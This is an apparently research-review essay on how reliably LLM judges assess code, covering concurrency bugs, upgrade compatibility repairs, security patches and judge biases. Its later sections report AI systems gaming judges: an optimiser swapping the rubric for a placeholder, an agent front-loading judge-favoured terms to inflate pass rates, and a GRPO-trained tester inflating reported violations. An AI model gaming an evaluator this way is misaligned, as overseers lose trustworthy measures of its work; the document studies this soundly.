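No published study seems to measure how often LLM judges accept code with a fault like the double sale. Direct tests of judges on retries, database migrations and breaking interface changes also seem to be rare. Most of the evidence below measures how often tests miss such faults or how often models produce them, so any conclusion about judges is an inference.

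That inference is weaker than it seems. A test finds the double sale only if it runs the steps in a bad order, but a reader can find it by recognising the pattern of reading a value, checking it and then writing back a new one. This is a textbook mistake, and a current model may well spot it in a function as short as `buy`. It would be harder to spot if the read and the write were in different files, or if a transaction surrounded them. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), a field report on production systems, reports that judges gave too much credit for clean structure, good names and descriptive comments, and too little weight to defects that require reasoning about the running program.

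Judges could also reject correct code. Jin and Chen found that some false rejections were based on requirements that weren't in the task, and a judge could easily object to almost any code that "this might fail under concurrent requests". An experiment would therefore need correct versions as well as faulty ones.

The labels for such an experiment can't come from ordinary tests. Huang, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) had the same problem in *CONCUR*, where they tested how well 23 models write concurrent Java programs. Their benchmark has 43 problems from a textbook and 72 variants. They graded the programs with Java PathFinder, a model checker that runs the steps of a program's threads in their possible orders and looks for errors such as deadlocks, where threads wait for each other forever.

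Two threads with ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and three such threads in about 5.6 trillion. *CONCUR* therefore keeps the number of threads and repetitions small, and stops exploring at ten times the depth that the reference solution needs. A manual check confirmed 92% of the bugs that the method reported. The benchmark excludes tasks that involve databases, so it contains nothing quite like `buy`.

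Model checking also needs a rule to check. PathFinder's race detector looks for threads that use the same variable without coordination, but in the first version of `buy` the database coordinates each individual operation correctly. A search through all 16 orders would expose the double sale only if someone had specified that the number of orders must not exceed the original stock. A judge has the same problem when the task description doesn't mention simultaneous buyers.

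### An upgrade that changes what old code prints

Compatibility faults can appear without any change to the code under review. *Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines how language models repair programs after an upgrade to the programming language or database they depend on. In one example, a value from an enumeration (a fixed list of named values) used to print as `Priority.HIGH` and now prints as `3`. A program with this problem might look like this.

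```python
class Priority(IntEnum):
    NORMAL = 2
    HIGH = 3

def log_line(ticket):
    return ticket.id + " " + str(ticket.priority)
```

An urgent ticket produces the log line `T-17 Priority.HIGH` in Python 3.9 but `T-17 3` in Python 3.12. Suppose another program alerts the engineer on duty whenever it finds a log line ending in `Priority.HIGH`. After the upgrade it finds none and raises no error, just as it would on a day without urgent tickets.

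The tidiest repair is to replace `str(ticket.priority)` with `ticket.priority.name`. The line then reads `T-17 HIGH`, which is clearer than either earlier version, but the alert still doesn't work. Using `"Priority." + ticket.priority.name` instead restores the old line exactly. A judge who sees only `log_line` has no basis for preferring this clumsier repair, because the alert that depends on the old format is in the other program.

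Running the code exposes this fault, since the results differ for any urgent ticket. In Chen and colleagues' version of the task, the old program already fails a check on an ordinary input. Their example with Python's `sum()` is harder to catch. Python 3.12 adds decimal numbers more accurately, so `sum([0.1] * 10)` gives 1.0 instead of 0.9999999999999999, and a recalculated total may no longer match the one stored in a ledger. A check with ordinary amounts can still pass, because amounts such as 10.50 and 2.25 add up to the same total in the old and new versions.

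A correct repair has to restore the less accurate result. That would look like a regression to a judge with no information about the ledger.

### Typical inputs and one edge input

Chen and colleagues built 73 tasks from 60 documented changes in Python, Node.js (which runs JavaScript outside a browser) and the database SQLite. Seven of the tasks were controls that the upgrade didn't affect. A repair was correct if it satisfied the task's hidden contract, a set of rules about the program's output and the files it leaves behind. The researchers checked each contract on inputs that the repairing models never saw.

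They then compared release gates, which are checks that decide whether a repaired program ships. Every gate ran the program and tested its output against the stated requirement, but the gates used different sets of inputs. In the main part of the study, a repair was a choice among prepared code fragments, so the researchers could run every possible repair and count exactly how many wrong ones each gate would release.

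| Inputs that the gate ran | Wrong repairs released (%) |
|---|---|
| Typical inputs only | 41.0 |
| Typical inputs and one edge input written from the release note | 6.5 |
| Typical inputs and one input written by a model | 13.0 |
| Typical inputs and up to three inputs written by a model | 7.0 |
| The same, without those the model thought no longer mattered | 15.7 |

The edge input, such as a list of amounts whose total depends on how they are added, tests the behaviour that the release note describes. Every gate in the table rejected 1.0% of correct repairs, so adding the edge input didn't block more of them.

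The researchers wrote down their hypotheses and decision rules in advance, but they disclose that they already knew some of these results by then, including the fall from 47.1% to 6.1% on a set of newly added changes. The later runs with repairing models are a cleaner test. With typical inputs alone, the gate released 98 wrong repairs in 456 attempts by Qwen3-8B and 71 in 456 attempts by gpt-oss-20b. Adding the edge input reduced these numbers to 24 and 8. For GPT-5.6-luna, a low-cost commercial model, the number fell from 22 to 7, a difference that could be due to chance.

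The 41.0% figure depends on which wrong repairs were available, so it doesn't apply to checks on typical inputs in general. When the researchers enlarged the menu from 405 fragments to 1,491, the figure fell to 27.8% because most of the additional wrong repairs failed visibly. The number of wrong programs that passed the checks on typical inputs still rose from 113 to 445.

A third stage added 233 fragments that reproduce the old output on typical inputs. Of the 297 wrong programs made from these, 31 still passed the edge input (16.8% when averaged over tasks). Some of those 31 used a number slightly off a documented limit. One edge input tests only one point in the range where behaviour changed, so a program can be right there and wrong nearby. Of the 297, 24 passed the inputs written by a model, and only 10 passed both sets.

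Of the study's results, the last row of the table comes closest to testing a model's judgment about compatibility. GPT-5.6-luna wrote the additional inputs from the release note and stated for each whether the program still had to produce its old output. It answered no for 35 of the 176. Dropping those 35 raised the share of wrong repairs released from 7.0% to 15.7%, because those inputs were disproportionately the ones that revealed the change. The model apparently took a documented change as a sign that callers no longer needed the old behaviour, although the task was to preserve it.

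### Programs that the models wrote in full

Results are easier to count when models choose among fragments than when they do ordinary programming, but the task is less realistic. In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues had three models write the whole repaired program, four times for each of 52 tasks. The table covers the programs that ran without an error on the typical input. The two middle columns are averages over the documented changes, and the last two are calculated from the paper's counts.

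| Model | Wrong programs | Wrong programs released, typical inputs (%) | Wrong programs released, with edge input (%) | Released programs that are wrong, typical inputs (%) | Released programs that are wrong, with edge input (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 43 | 51.7 | 11.4 | 21 | 6 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 65 | 65.3 | 11.3 | 30 | 8 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 23 | 71.3 | 48.1 | 9 | 6 |

GPT-5.6-luna made the fewest mistakes, and the edge input caught the smallest share of them, 48.1%. That figure is imprecise because the 23 wrong programs come from only nine documented changes, but it fits what Jiang and colleagues found with contest programs, where judges found stronger models' mistakes harder to catch. A model that reads the release note carefully probably handles the case the note describes, so its remaining mistakes would be in other cases.

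With the edge input in place, 6% to 8% of the released programs were wrong for each of the three models. The two weaker models made more mistakes that the gate could catch.

The models also wrote tests for their own programs, including the expected outputs. These tests rejected 65% of gpt-oss-20b's correct programs and 13% of GPT-5.6-luna's because the expected outputs were wrong. They also passed 15 of GPT-5.6-luna's wrong programs that the typical input had not caught. The edge input caught only four of those 15.

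### A model that audited the rules

These gates all execute the program and apply fixed rules to its output, without using an LLM judge. The fall from 41.0% to 6.5% therefore isn't evidence of what a model would accept by reading the code. The study's evidence on LLM judges comes from an audit in which a model assessed the hidden contracts themselves.

GPT-5.6-luna audited each of the 73 contracts twice. Each time, it read the contract with the requirement, the release note and the old program, then answered five questions, including whether any rule was stricter than the requirement. The two runs gave the same answer 91% of the time (Cohen's kappa was 0.73), and an objection counted only if it appeared in both runs. The audit flagged 34 contracts, 20 of them for strictness.

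The paper's first author and two software practitioners who had no part in writing it later checked 40 of the contracts for strictness without seeing the audit's answers. The audit had flagged 11 of the 40 as too strict, and none of the reviewers agreed with any of those 11 judgments. Two reviewers found one other contract too strict, but the audit had objected to that one for a different reason. On this evidence, GPT-5.6-luna's objections about strictness were wrong, even though they were repeatable.

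The evidence is limited because the first author had helped write the contracts and knew the results, the team decided on the review only afterwards, and nobody checked the other four questions by hand. Most of the strictness objections concerned a rule that the repaired program must leave the same files behind as the old one. The requirements didn't mention files, so the model was right on a literal reading. The reviewers may have treated the rule as implied, just as a programmer might expect an upgrade to change only what was requested. Removing the rule didn't change the verdict on any repair.

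The results were quite different with other models. GPT-5.6-sol, a stronger model from the same family, flagged 13 of the 40 contracts for strictness, including 7 of the original 11. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged none. It agreed with each human reviewer on 38 or 39 of the 40, but the reviewers objected so rarely that approving every contract unread would have matched them just as often.

### Patches that only stop the crash

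A security patch has to remove the vulnerability without breaking legitimate uses. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) gives an example from PHP. The `range()` function builds a list of numbers between two limits, and the call `range(9.9, [])` made it treat the empty array as text and crash.

PHP's maintainers fixed the crash by correcting the condition that had misclassified the array. A second possible patch adds a check just before the dangerous line and raises an error unless both limits are text. It also stops the crash and passes every test PHP had at the time, but it rejects `range(9.9, '0')`, which PHP should accept by converting the text `'0'` to a number. Only a test for this call, which the maintainers added with their fix, distinguishes the two patches. A judge could easily prefer the second patch because checking a value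 before using it is normally good practice.

Le and colleagues collected 112 historical bugs from 84 open-source projects in C, C++, Go and Rust, along with the tests maintainers added when they fixed each bug. Three Claude models attempted every bug.

| Model | Stops the crash (%) | Passes the existing tests (%) | Passes the maintainers' added tests (%) | Crash-stopping patches that fail the added tests (%) |
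|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7 | 97.3 | 43.8 | 43.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8 | 94.6 | 48.2 | 43.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2 | 94.6 | 60.7 | 32.7 |

The existing tests hardly distinguished good patches from bad ones, because nearly every patch passed them, including many that failed the added tests. Opus 4.7 stopped the crash for 101 of the 112 bugs, but 33 of those patches failed the added tests.

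Some of the 33 patches may be acceptable, because the added tests come from one fix and may be too strict for other correct ones. OpenAI found this problem with some tests in SWE-bench Verified. Le and colleagues list conformity with a project's conventions among the things that such tests check. The PHP case is a clear compatibility fault, but they don't establish how many of the others are.

In another run with Sonnet 4.0 on the 62 Go bugs, the prompt included the short program that triggers the crash. The share of patches that stopped the crash rose from 69.4% to 95.2%, but the share that passed the added tests rose only from 41.9% to 48.4%.

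### A judge that has the developer's fix

*Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (Huang, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents on 534 bugs that crash the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and uses an LLM to judge their patches. With Claude Opus 4.5, an agent stopped 74.2% of the crashes at the first attempt. To find out how many of the patches were real repairs, the researchers had Gemini 3 Flash compare each one with the kernel developer's fix nine times and took the majority verdict. Two patches counted as equivalent only if their structure and logic were the same apart from variable names.

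By this standard, 19.9% of Opus 4.5's patches stopped the crash and matched the developer's fix. The true share of acceptable patches is between 19.9% and 74.2%, because a patch can be correct without matching the developer's. Some of the patches between those two figures return early and skip the faulty code. Others overwrite a bad value to prevent the crash, or repair one piece of data and leave related data inconsistent, much like lowering the stock without recording the order.

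Huang, Mathai and colleagues compared the judge with manual assessments of 79 patches from an earlier project.

| | Judge finds them equivalent | Judge finds them different | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent by manual assessment | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Different by manual assessment | 3 | 51 | 54 |
| Total | 23 | 56 | 79 |

The judge agreed with the manual assessment on 89.9% of the patches, and Cohen's kappa works out at 0.76. It wrongly declared 3 of the 54 non-equivalent patches equivalent, a false acceptance rate of about 6%, and missed 5 of the 25 equivalent ones. These figures slightly overstate the judge's accuracy, because the researchers tried four models on the same 79 patches and kept the best. Claude Opus 4.5, the runner-up, got two fewer right.

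This result is much better than most judges of code achieve, but the task is also much easier. The judge is given the developer's correct fix and only has to decide whether the patch does the same thing in the same way. It doesn't have to spot a missing lock unaided, because the developer's fix contains the lock. The 6% therefore can't be assumed to hold for a judge that reviews a new patch before any correct fix exists.

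Kernel crashes also show how long a fault that depends on timing can escape a test. A patched kernel may crash on one run and not on the next, so the benchmark runs each one 25 times. Of 5,340 patches by agents with Gemini 3 Pro, 285 survived the first five runs and crashed in a later one. If a fault appears in a share $q$ of runs, the chance that $n$ runs all miss it is

$$(1-q)^n$$

A fault that appears in 5% of runs goes undetected in five runs 77% of the time and in 25 runs 28% of the time. If a shop sells the same lamp twice only in the rare case that two requests overlap, 25 purchases made one after another would never reveal the fault.

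Reading doesn't depend on luck in this way, which is the best reason to try a judge on such faults. Le and colleagues' study already contains the patches needed for a direct test. Of Opus 4.7's patches, 33 stop the crash but fail the maintainers' added tests, and 68 stop the crash and pass those tests. A judge could read each patch with the bug report and the surrounding code, but without the maintainers' fix or its tests. Someone would first have to remove any of the 33 that fail for an unfair reason. If at least 29 remained and the judge rejected them all, that would show with 95% confidence that it accepts fewer than 10% of such patches. The result would be useful only if the judge didn't also reject most of the 68 good patches.

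## Judges in working evaluation systems

Some software teams already let LLM judges make decisions about code from their own repositories. Their reports are less controlled than the experiments described so far, but they cover real code changes and sometimes describe what happened after a system acted on the judge's score.

*Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025) describes a judge that screens an agent's patches before engineers see them. The team wanted to keep poor patches away from engineers because such patches waste reviewers' time and can reduce engineers' trust in the agent. On a benchmark based on engineers' preferences, the judge correctly rejected 72 unacceptable patches and wrongly rejected 11 acceptable ones, so 87% of its rejections were right. That figure covers only rejections, so it doesn't measure how many unacceptable patches the judge let through.

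Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested a stricter judge in *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*. It rejected 219 of 504 patches that had passed the tests reproducing the original bug. About 61% of these rejections cited a rubric rule, such as one on coding style or memory management, so many of the rejected patches may have worked. Some rejections were plainly mistaken. In five, the judge's reasons mentioned compilation errors, although the code had already run and passed the tests.

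### Faros's audit of failed patches

A judge can also favour some models over others when a company compares them. Faros AI's *The effort halo* audits a judge used for such comparisons. Faros sells engineering analytics, and its post ends by inviting readers to request a demo. The company also published a paper in November 2026, *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, with code and data from a larger test of the judge on SWE-bench Verified.

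Faros adapted Raghavendra and colleagues' method, in which one model writes a rubric for each task and a second scores patches against it without running them. A rubric typically has about ten weighted yes-or-no criteria, and a patch's score, from 0 to 1, is the weighted share of criteria it meets. In the paper, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the criteria and GPT-5.4 judged 7,291 patches from 15 systems. On tasks with both passing and failing patches, a random passing patch outscored a random failing one about 83% of the time. Passing patches averaged 0.84 and failing ones 0.51, but 645 of the 3,606 failing patches scored at least as high as the average passing patch.

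Faros's audit took 217 feature requests from SWE-bench Pro that seven models had attempted, kept only the patches that failed the tests, and averaged the judge's scores for each model. The averages ranged from 0.68 for Gemini Flash-Lite 3.1 to 0.87 for Gemini Flash 3. A model that solved 16% of the tasks scored higher on its failures than one that solved 33%. The spread remained when Faros kept only patches that passed none of a task's tests, and the model that solved 16% then had the highest average, 0.86.

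Faros concluded that the judge gives extra credit to failed code whose structure resembles a thorough engineer's work, which it calls the effort halo. Each model has a characteristic way of writing code, and so does each harness, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. The extra credit would therefore shift a system's average score by a fairly constant amount, and grading more tasks would not remove that shift.

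### How much of the offset is style?

A patch that passes no tests can still be reasonable. In one SWE-bench Verified task, a date field in the Django web framework crashes when someone enters a very large year. Thirteen of the 15 systems caught the error with Django's existing code for bad dates, which returns what the user typed. The tests require the text `0-0-0`, which isn't in the task description, so every system failed. The judge gave nine of the patches a score of 1.0, which is hard to call a mistake. OpenAI's audit found similar faults in SWE-bench Pro. Faros looked for nearly correct patches that failed for a mechanical reason, such as a broken import, and found that they made up only about 1% of the high-scoring failures on Verified, but that check doesn't cover tests that are too strict.

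Other high scores are real errors. A patch for the astronomy library Astropy scored 0.943 even though a badly indented line stopped the code from loading. The scores also contain random error. Four systems produced the same patch, a one-line change to a Django setting, but three of them scored 0.76 and the fourth scored 0.24.

Faros's main evidence that style affects scores is that the same base model scored differently in different harnesses. In its post, Faros says this comparison holds capability constant, but a better harness also helps a model solve more tasks. The table also shows the share of tasks solved, which Faros's paper gives for leaderboard entries with the same names.

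| Base model | Harness | Average score on failed patches | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Agentless | 0.68 | 51.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Tools | 0.62 | 50.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-agent | 0.47 | 34.6 |
| GPT-4o | Agentless | 0.61 | 39.1 |
| GPT-4o | SWE-agent | 0.40 | 26.0 |

For both base models, the highest and lowest scores differ by 0.21, but the system with the highest score also solves 13 to 17 percentage points more tasks than the one with the lowest, and its failures are probably closer to correct. The Claude entries may also use different versions of the model, because the SWE-agent entry dates from June 2024 and the other two use a version from October.

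Agentless and Tools with Claude are a fairer comparison because they use the same version of Claude and solve almost the same share of tasks. Their scores differ by 0.06. The three entries without Agentless lie close to a straight line, with the score rising by about 0.009 for each additional percentage point of tasks solved. The two Agentless entries are 0.06 and 0.09 above that line. Five entries are very little data, but they suggest that less than half of the 0.21 difference is specific to the harness.

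The larger test on Verified also suggests that capability, more than style, influences the scores. Even among patches that passed none of the tests they were supposed to fix, ranking the 15 systems by average score gave almost the same order as ranking them by tasks solved (a rank correlation of 0.968, where 1 is a perfect match). Style could be the main influence on these scores only if it followed capability very closely.

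Some results are hard to explain this way, including that of the model that solved 16% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks. However, each model's average covers a different set of failures, and the weaker model must have failed more of the easy tasks. Faros also compared four current systems that each solved between 58% and 68% of the selected tasks. Their scores on patches that passed no tests differed by up to 0.10. The highest-scoring system solved 60% of the tasks and the lowest-scoring solved 66%. An offset between 0.05 and 0.10 therefore seems plausible, which would still matter in a close comparison. Faros now treats differences below about 0.07 as ties, which corresponds to roughly ten percentage points in tasks solved.

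### Failed attempts to raise the score

Faros first suspected that comments were inflating the scores, because the models with unexpectedly high scores wrote more of them. To test this, it changed only the comments in failed patches. The average score changed by −0.009 when Faros added neutral comments, by +0.003 when it added comments claiming the patch was correct and complete, and by −0.006 when it removed the model's own comments. None of these changes was distinguishable from zero.

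Faros next considered whether logging and error handling explained the unexpectedly high scores. Across models, these scores had a correlation of 0.71 with the amount of logging and 0.54 with error handling. If these figures cover the seven models in the first audit, even the larger correlation could easily be due to chance. Faros then had a model add about nine logging lines, four error-handling wrappers and five professional-sounding comments to each of 149 failed Python patches. The average score fell by 0.05 for these patches, by 0.07 for TypeScript and JavaScript patches, and by 0.03 for Go patches. Larger additions lowered scores more.

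The biggest losses were on criteria about staying within the scope of the task. This protection may therefore come from the rubric, which penalises unnecessary changes, and a judge without such criteria could react differently. The judges that Moon and colleagues tested, which gave one overall verdict, accepted more programs when a comment labelled them correct. The Faros judge is newer, scores separate criteria and was tested here only on failed patches, so the reason for the difference is unclear.

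Faros rules out these features and attributes the offset to the overall structure of the code, such as how a model divides up the logic and chooses abstractions. It acknowledges that it inferred this by elimination. Faulty tests or differences in the quality of failed patches could also explain the offset. A direct experiment would have a model rewrite a failed patch in another model's style, confirm that the patch's behaviour is unchanged, and score both versions.

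### Failed patches from more capable agents

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) studied a related problem without Faros's involvement. Li collected 35 public SWE-bench Verified submissions that used a simple harness called mini-SWE-agent, and had three judges assess their patches for 250 tasks. With the task accounted for, the judges accepted more failed patches from more capable agents. Eight configurations of another harness, OpenHands, showed the same pattern on the same tasks.

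Better agents may write mistakes that are harder to spot, as Jiang and colleagues' results on contest programs also suggest. They may also write more correct patches that faulty tests reject, which would raise the measured false-acceptance rate even for a perfect judge. An independent human review of the patches could separate these two explanations, but Li's study still lacks one. Li also randomly varied whether the judge saw the agent's closing message and found no detectable effect on false acceptance. This fits Faros's finding that adding persuasive comments did not raise scores.

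A team that upgrades its agent can mistake a change in the judge's errors for progress. Suppose the old and new versions both solve 60% of tasks, and the judge accepts 90% of the correct patches from each. It accepts 30% of the old version's wrong patches but 40% of the new version's, because the new version's wrong patches look better. The judged success rate rises from 66% to 70%, although the new version solves no more tasks than the old one.

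The team might try to correct for the judge's errors using rates it measured on the old version. If the judge accepts a share $a$ of correct patches, a share $b$ of wrong ones and a share $q$ overall, the estimated success rate is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{q-b}{a-b}$$

Applying the old version's rates to the new version gives $(0.70 - 0.30)/(0.90 - 0.30)$, or about 67%, so the false improvement grows from 4 points to nearly 7. In Li's data, reusing the old version's rates raised the error in comparisons from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Some of that increase is noise, because the division also magnifies sampling error. Faros estimates each model's offset from tasks with tests and uses it to adjust close comparisons. Li's result suggests that Faros would need a new estimate for every new version.

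### Seeing a defect and misvaluing it

The code cases in Wahi's field report come from a judge that rated whole codebases from 1 to 5. One was a busy backend service that allocated memory inside a loop and never released it, so it would eventually run out of memory and crash. The judge praised its idiomatic style and conventional names and gave it 4 for robustness, while the human expert gave it 1. Another was a user-interface component that subscribed to events when it started but didn't unsubscribe when it closed. Memory use grew each time someone opened it, and old subscriptions kept responding to events for screens that no longer existed. The judge gave it 4 overall and the expert gave it 2.

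The third case was a utility library with production passwords written into the code and error handling that silently discarded every parsing error. The judge gave it a 4 and praised the error handling as defensive. A small function of this kind might look like this:

```python
def read_discount(text):
    try:
        return float(text)
    except Exception:
        return 0.0
```

If someone types `12,5` instead of `12.5`, the function returns a discount of zero without raising an error, so customers pay full price. The function presumably looks defensive because it never crashes, but a crash would have revealed the mistake.

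A judge can miss a defect, or it can notice the defect and misjudge how much it matters. The judge of the utility library noticed and described the error handling but counted it as a strength. The judge that gave the leaking service a 4 may have missed the leak or considered it minor. Asking a judge what `read_discount` does with `12,5` would separate the two errors. If it answers correctly and still gives a high score, it has misjudged how much the defect matters.

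Missing a defect and misjudging its seriousness need different remedies. Running the code or telling the judge to look for leaks may help it find a defect it had missed. Neither shows how serious the defect is, and Wahi reworded the rubric over several rounds with no clear gain. Judges can also treat a trivial defect as serious. In one of Wahi's contract reviews, an agent correctly flagged an unlawful three-year term with automatic renewal, but the judge failed it for not flagging a stray semicolon instead.

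These cases show that such errors happen, but not how often. Wahi chose the three codebases as illustrations from a set of 54 repositories. Senior engineers scored 15 of these, and a model labelled the other 39 after being tuned to within 0.3 points of the engineers on average. For most of the set, a judge that matches the reference labels is therefore agreeing with another model, which may share its preferences. All the models came from one family, each result came from a single run, and Wahi could not release the systems for others to test.

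### Optimising against a judge

A judge's errors do more harm when a system keeps trying until its score rises. The simplest case is an agent that cannot solve a task but resubmits its work after every rejection. If the judge accepts 5% of wrong attempts and each verdict is independent, it has a 64% chance of accepting at least one of 20 wrong attempts and a 92% chance of accepting at least one of 50. Similar attempts often get the same verdict, so the real figures may be lower, but a low false acceptance rate on single attempts still gives little protection.

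Training also changes which attempts the model makes. Suppose that at the start, 10% of a model's solutions are correct, 89% are wrong in ordinary ways, and 1% are wrong but polished. The judge accepts 80% of the correct solutions, 10% of the ordinary wrong ones and 95% of the polished wrong ones. Each round of training weights each kind's share by its acceptance rate, so after $k$ rounds, a kind with initial share $s$ and acceptance rate $r$ has a share proportional to $s r^k$.

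| Round | Correct (%) | Ordinary wrong (%) | Polished wrong (%) | Accepted by the judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 89 | 1 | 18 |
| 3 | 84 | 1 | 14 | 81 |
| 10 | 64 | 0 | 36 | 85 |
| 20 | 24 | 0 | 76 | 91 |

Training with this judge improves the model a great deal at first, then reverses most of the gain. The acceptance rate rises throughout, so it doesn't reveal the decline. A test before training would have found that the judge accepts 11% of wrong solutions, but after 20 rounds it accepts 95%. The average false acceptance rate matters less in training than whether the model can learn to produce a kind of wrong solution that the judge accepts more often than correct ones. Real training is more complicated, but the same thing can happen whenever such solutions exist.

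Faros's failure to raise scores is only weak evidence that its judge would hold up if a model were trained against it. Faros tried a few additions chosen in advance, whereas a model in training would produce a great many variants, and training would reinforce those that raised its score.

Wahi also saw optimisation go wrong in the code-quality work, where the optimiser was rewriting the judge's instructions to bring its scores closer to the reference labels. In an early prototype, it replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge's answers no longer contained any scores, and the surrounding software silently filled in a 3 for everything. This lowered the average error from 0.96 to 0.92 points, so the original judge was evidently poor. The system selected the empty rubric as an improvement, and only a human check caught the mistake.

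With a later version of its prompt, the judge matched the reference scores exactly on 80% of the 15 repositories used to tune the prompt, but on only 51.9% of all 54. If the 54 include those 15 with the same results, the rate on the other 39 was about 41%.

### Two cases from outside code

The clearest examples of systems being optimised to exploit a judge's preferences come from fields other than code. In Wahi's legal work, an optimiser rewrote the instructions of an agent that reviews contract clauses, and an LLM judge compared the agent's reasons with a human reviewer's. The judge favoured certain terms, and the optimiser exploited this by having the agent begin every explanation with a fixed passage full of them. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the agent became no better at finding faulty clauses. The size of the increase is uncertain because the two percentages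 may cover different sets of cases. No single suite in Wahi's list, with between 9 and 100 cases each, could produce both.

Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) observed the same problem in *PROBE* while training a model's weights. They trained a small model to test a flight-booking assistant by playing a customer, and rewarded the model when the assistant broke any of 20 rules. For 16 of the rules, fixed checks on the conversation and booking records decided whether the assistant had broken them. An LLM judge helped decide the other four during training, including one that required explicit confirmation before any change to a booking.

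When the tester was trained with a method called GRPO, the judge's count of missing confirmations rose from 133 to 302. A fixed check later confirmed none of them. The assistant had few chances to commit real violations, since it placed only six holds and three bookings in an evaluation of the GRPO-trained tester. Two of the researchers also labelled 208 examples of the four judged rules by hand. The judge's labels matched theirs on 39.6% of the examples, and none of the missing confirmations it had reported was real.

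The effect depended on the training method. GRPO compares several messages and uses the size of the differences in their rewards, so an inflated reward affects training directly. DPO, another method in the study, uses only which message scored best and which scored worst, and it showed no such rise. The overall result changed little. When Mishra and colleagues rescored everything with fixed checks, the share of rules that the best testers had caught the assistant breaking fell from 60% to 55%, and no ranking changed. The judge had influenced only a few rules, and fixed checks protected the rest.

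In code, tests can take the place of those fixed checks. In Shum and colleagues' training experiment on code, one of two similar scorers made training collapse, a failure that is at least easy to notice. If a model instead learns to write polished wrong code, the judge's score keeps rising, and only tests kept out of the reward can show that the code is getting worse.

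## Trials of countermeasures

A team with an unreliable judge can reword the judge's prompt, change the judge, or run the code instead of relying on a model to read it. Researchers have tried all of these, but most trials measured only one of the three failures.

### Changing the prompt

Asking a judge to write test cases before scoring is meant to reduce presentation bias. Moon and colleagues tried this with Gemini 2.0 Flash on their Python contest programs. The model first read only the problem and wrote at least three test cases, each with an input and an expected output, so comments in the program could not influence the tests. It then received the program and worked through the tests by reasoning, without running the code.

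Each cell gives the percentage of correct programs that the judge accepted, followed by the percentage of incorrect ones.

| Edit to the program | Usual prompt | Test-writing prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.7 / 36.5 | 63.8 / 30.3 |
| "Correct code" comment | 88.1 / 48.2 | 71.9 / 37.0 |
| Misleading description | 68.8 / 23.5 | 60.5 / 26.8 |
| Renamed variables | 84.3 / 48.2 | 69.5 / 37.7 |

Across all six edits, the average shift fell from 8.4 to 4.1 points for incorrect programs, but only from 5.2 to 4.2 for correct ones. Misleading descriptions lost most of their effect. The "correct code" comment still raised acceptance of correct programs by about 8 points, as it had with the usual prompt.

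The judge's accuracy on unedited programs also fell, from 71.6% to 66.8%, mainly because it rejected many more correct ones. With the usual prompt, accuracy was about 70% even when every program contained the "correct code" comment. The model may have written wrong expected outputs or made mistakes when it traced the code, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. Running the tests would eliminate only the tracing mistakes.

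Wahi tried to correct a different failure, the high scores that a judge gave to codebases with serious defects. The table compares six versions of the judge's prompt on 54 repositories. The numbers of exact matches are calculated from the published percentages.

| Round | Change to the prompt | Exact matches with the reference score | Agreement (%) | Average error (points out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
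| 1 | Original rubric | 25 | 46.3 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter score definitions | 24 | 44.4 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Maximum score for backend memory leaks | 25 | 46.3 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 24 | 44.4 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Maximum score for unclosed subscriptions in user interfaces | 23 | 42.6 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Rationale before the score | 28 | 51.9 | 0.57 |

Four rounds of changes to the rubric never raised exact agreement above the original 46.3%. Capping the scores of repositories with memory leaks can't help if the judge doesn't notice the leak. Even a cap that worked would barely change exact agreement across all 54 repositories, because it affects only those with leaks. Wahi lists score caps as a partial remedy whose effect nobody has measured.

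The sixth version kept the rubric's wording and only moved the rationale ahead of the score. When a model scores first, it can't base the score on reasons it hasn't written yet, and it may then write them simply to justify the score. With the rationale first, agreement rose from 42.6% to 51.9%.

This change takes little effort and is probably worth making, but the evidence for it is weak. The judge matched five more repositories than in round 5 and three more than with the original rubric. If the new order made no real difference and exactly five results changed, all five would change in the same direction one time in 16. If more than five changed, with some going each way, the evidence is weaker still. Each figure also comes from a single run. Most of the reference scores came from a model, so the judge may partly have come to score more like that model. The final prompt also did much better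 on the 15 repositories used for tuning than on the full set.

Having judges write out their reasoning before the verdict doesn't prevent presentation bias either. The judges in the contest-program experiment did so every time, and two words in a comment still changed the result.

### Changing the judge

A committee of models that must agree unanimously is meant to reduce false acceptances, because a wrong solution has to get past every member. Ullah and Serwadda (2026) tested this on database queries in *Vibe Coding on Trial*. They had 15 open models write a MySQL query for each of 82 requests about an online shop. A query counted as correct if it returned the same results as a human-written one on ten databases with different contents. The six models that wrote the most correct queries then judged all 492 queries the six had written, and Ullah and Serwadda evaluated all 63 possible committees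 of these six.

Some single judges accepted nearly every correct query but also more than 60% of the wrong ones. The best committees of two or three also accepted nearly every correct query, but still just under 60% of the wrong ones. Committees of four or five accepted far fewer wrong queries but rejected more correct ones. These figures are approximate because the paper presents most committee results as charts.

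If two judges each accepted 60% of wrong queries and their errors were independent, both would accept the same wrong query only 36% of the time, and three such judges would do so 22% of the time. The actual improvement was much smaller, which suggests that the judges in a group mostly accept the same wrong queries, just as quite different kinds of judges preferred the same wrong contest programs. Part of the improvement may be luck. The researchers chose the best of 15 pairs and the best of 20 groups of three, using the same queries on which they measured performance, but had only six single judges to choose from.

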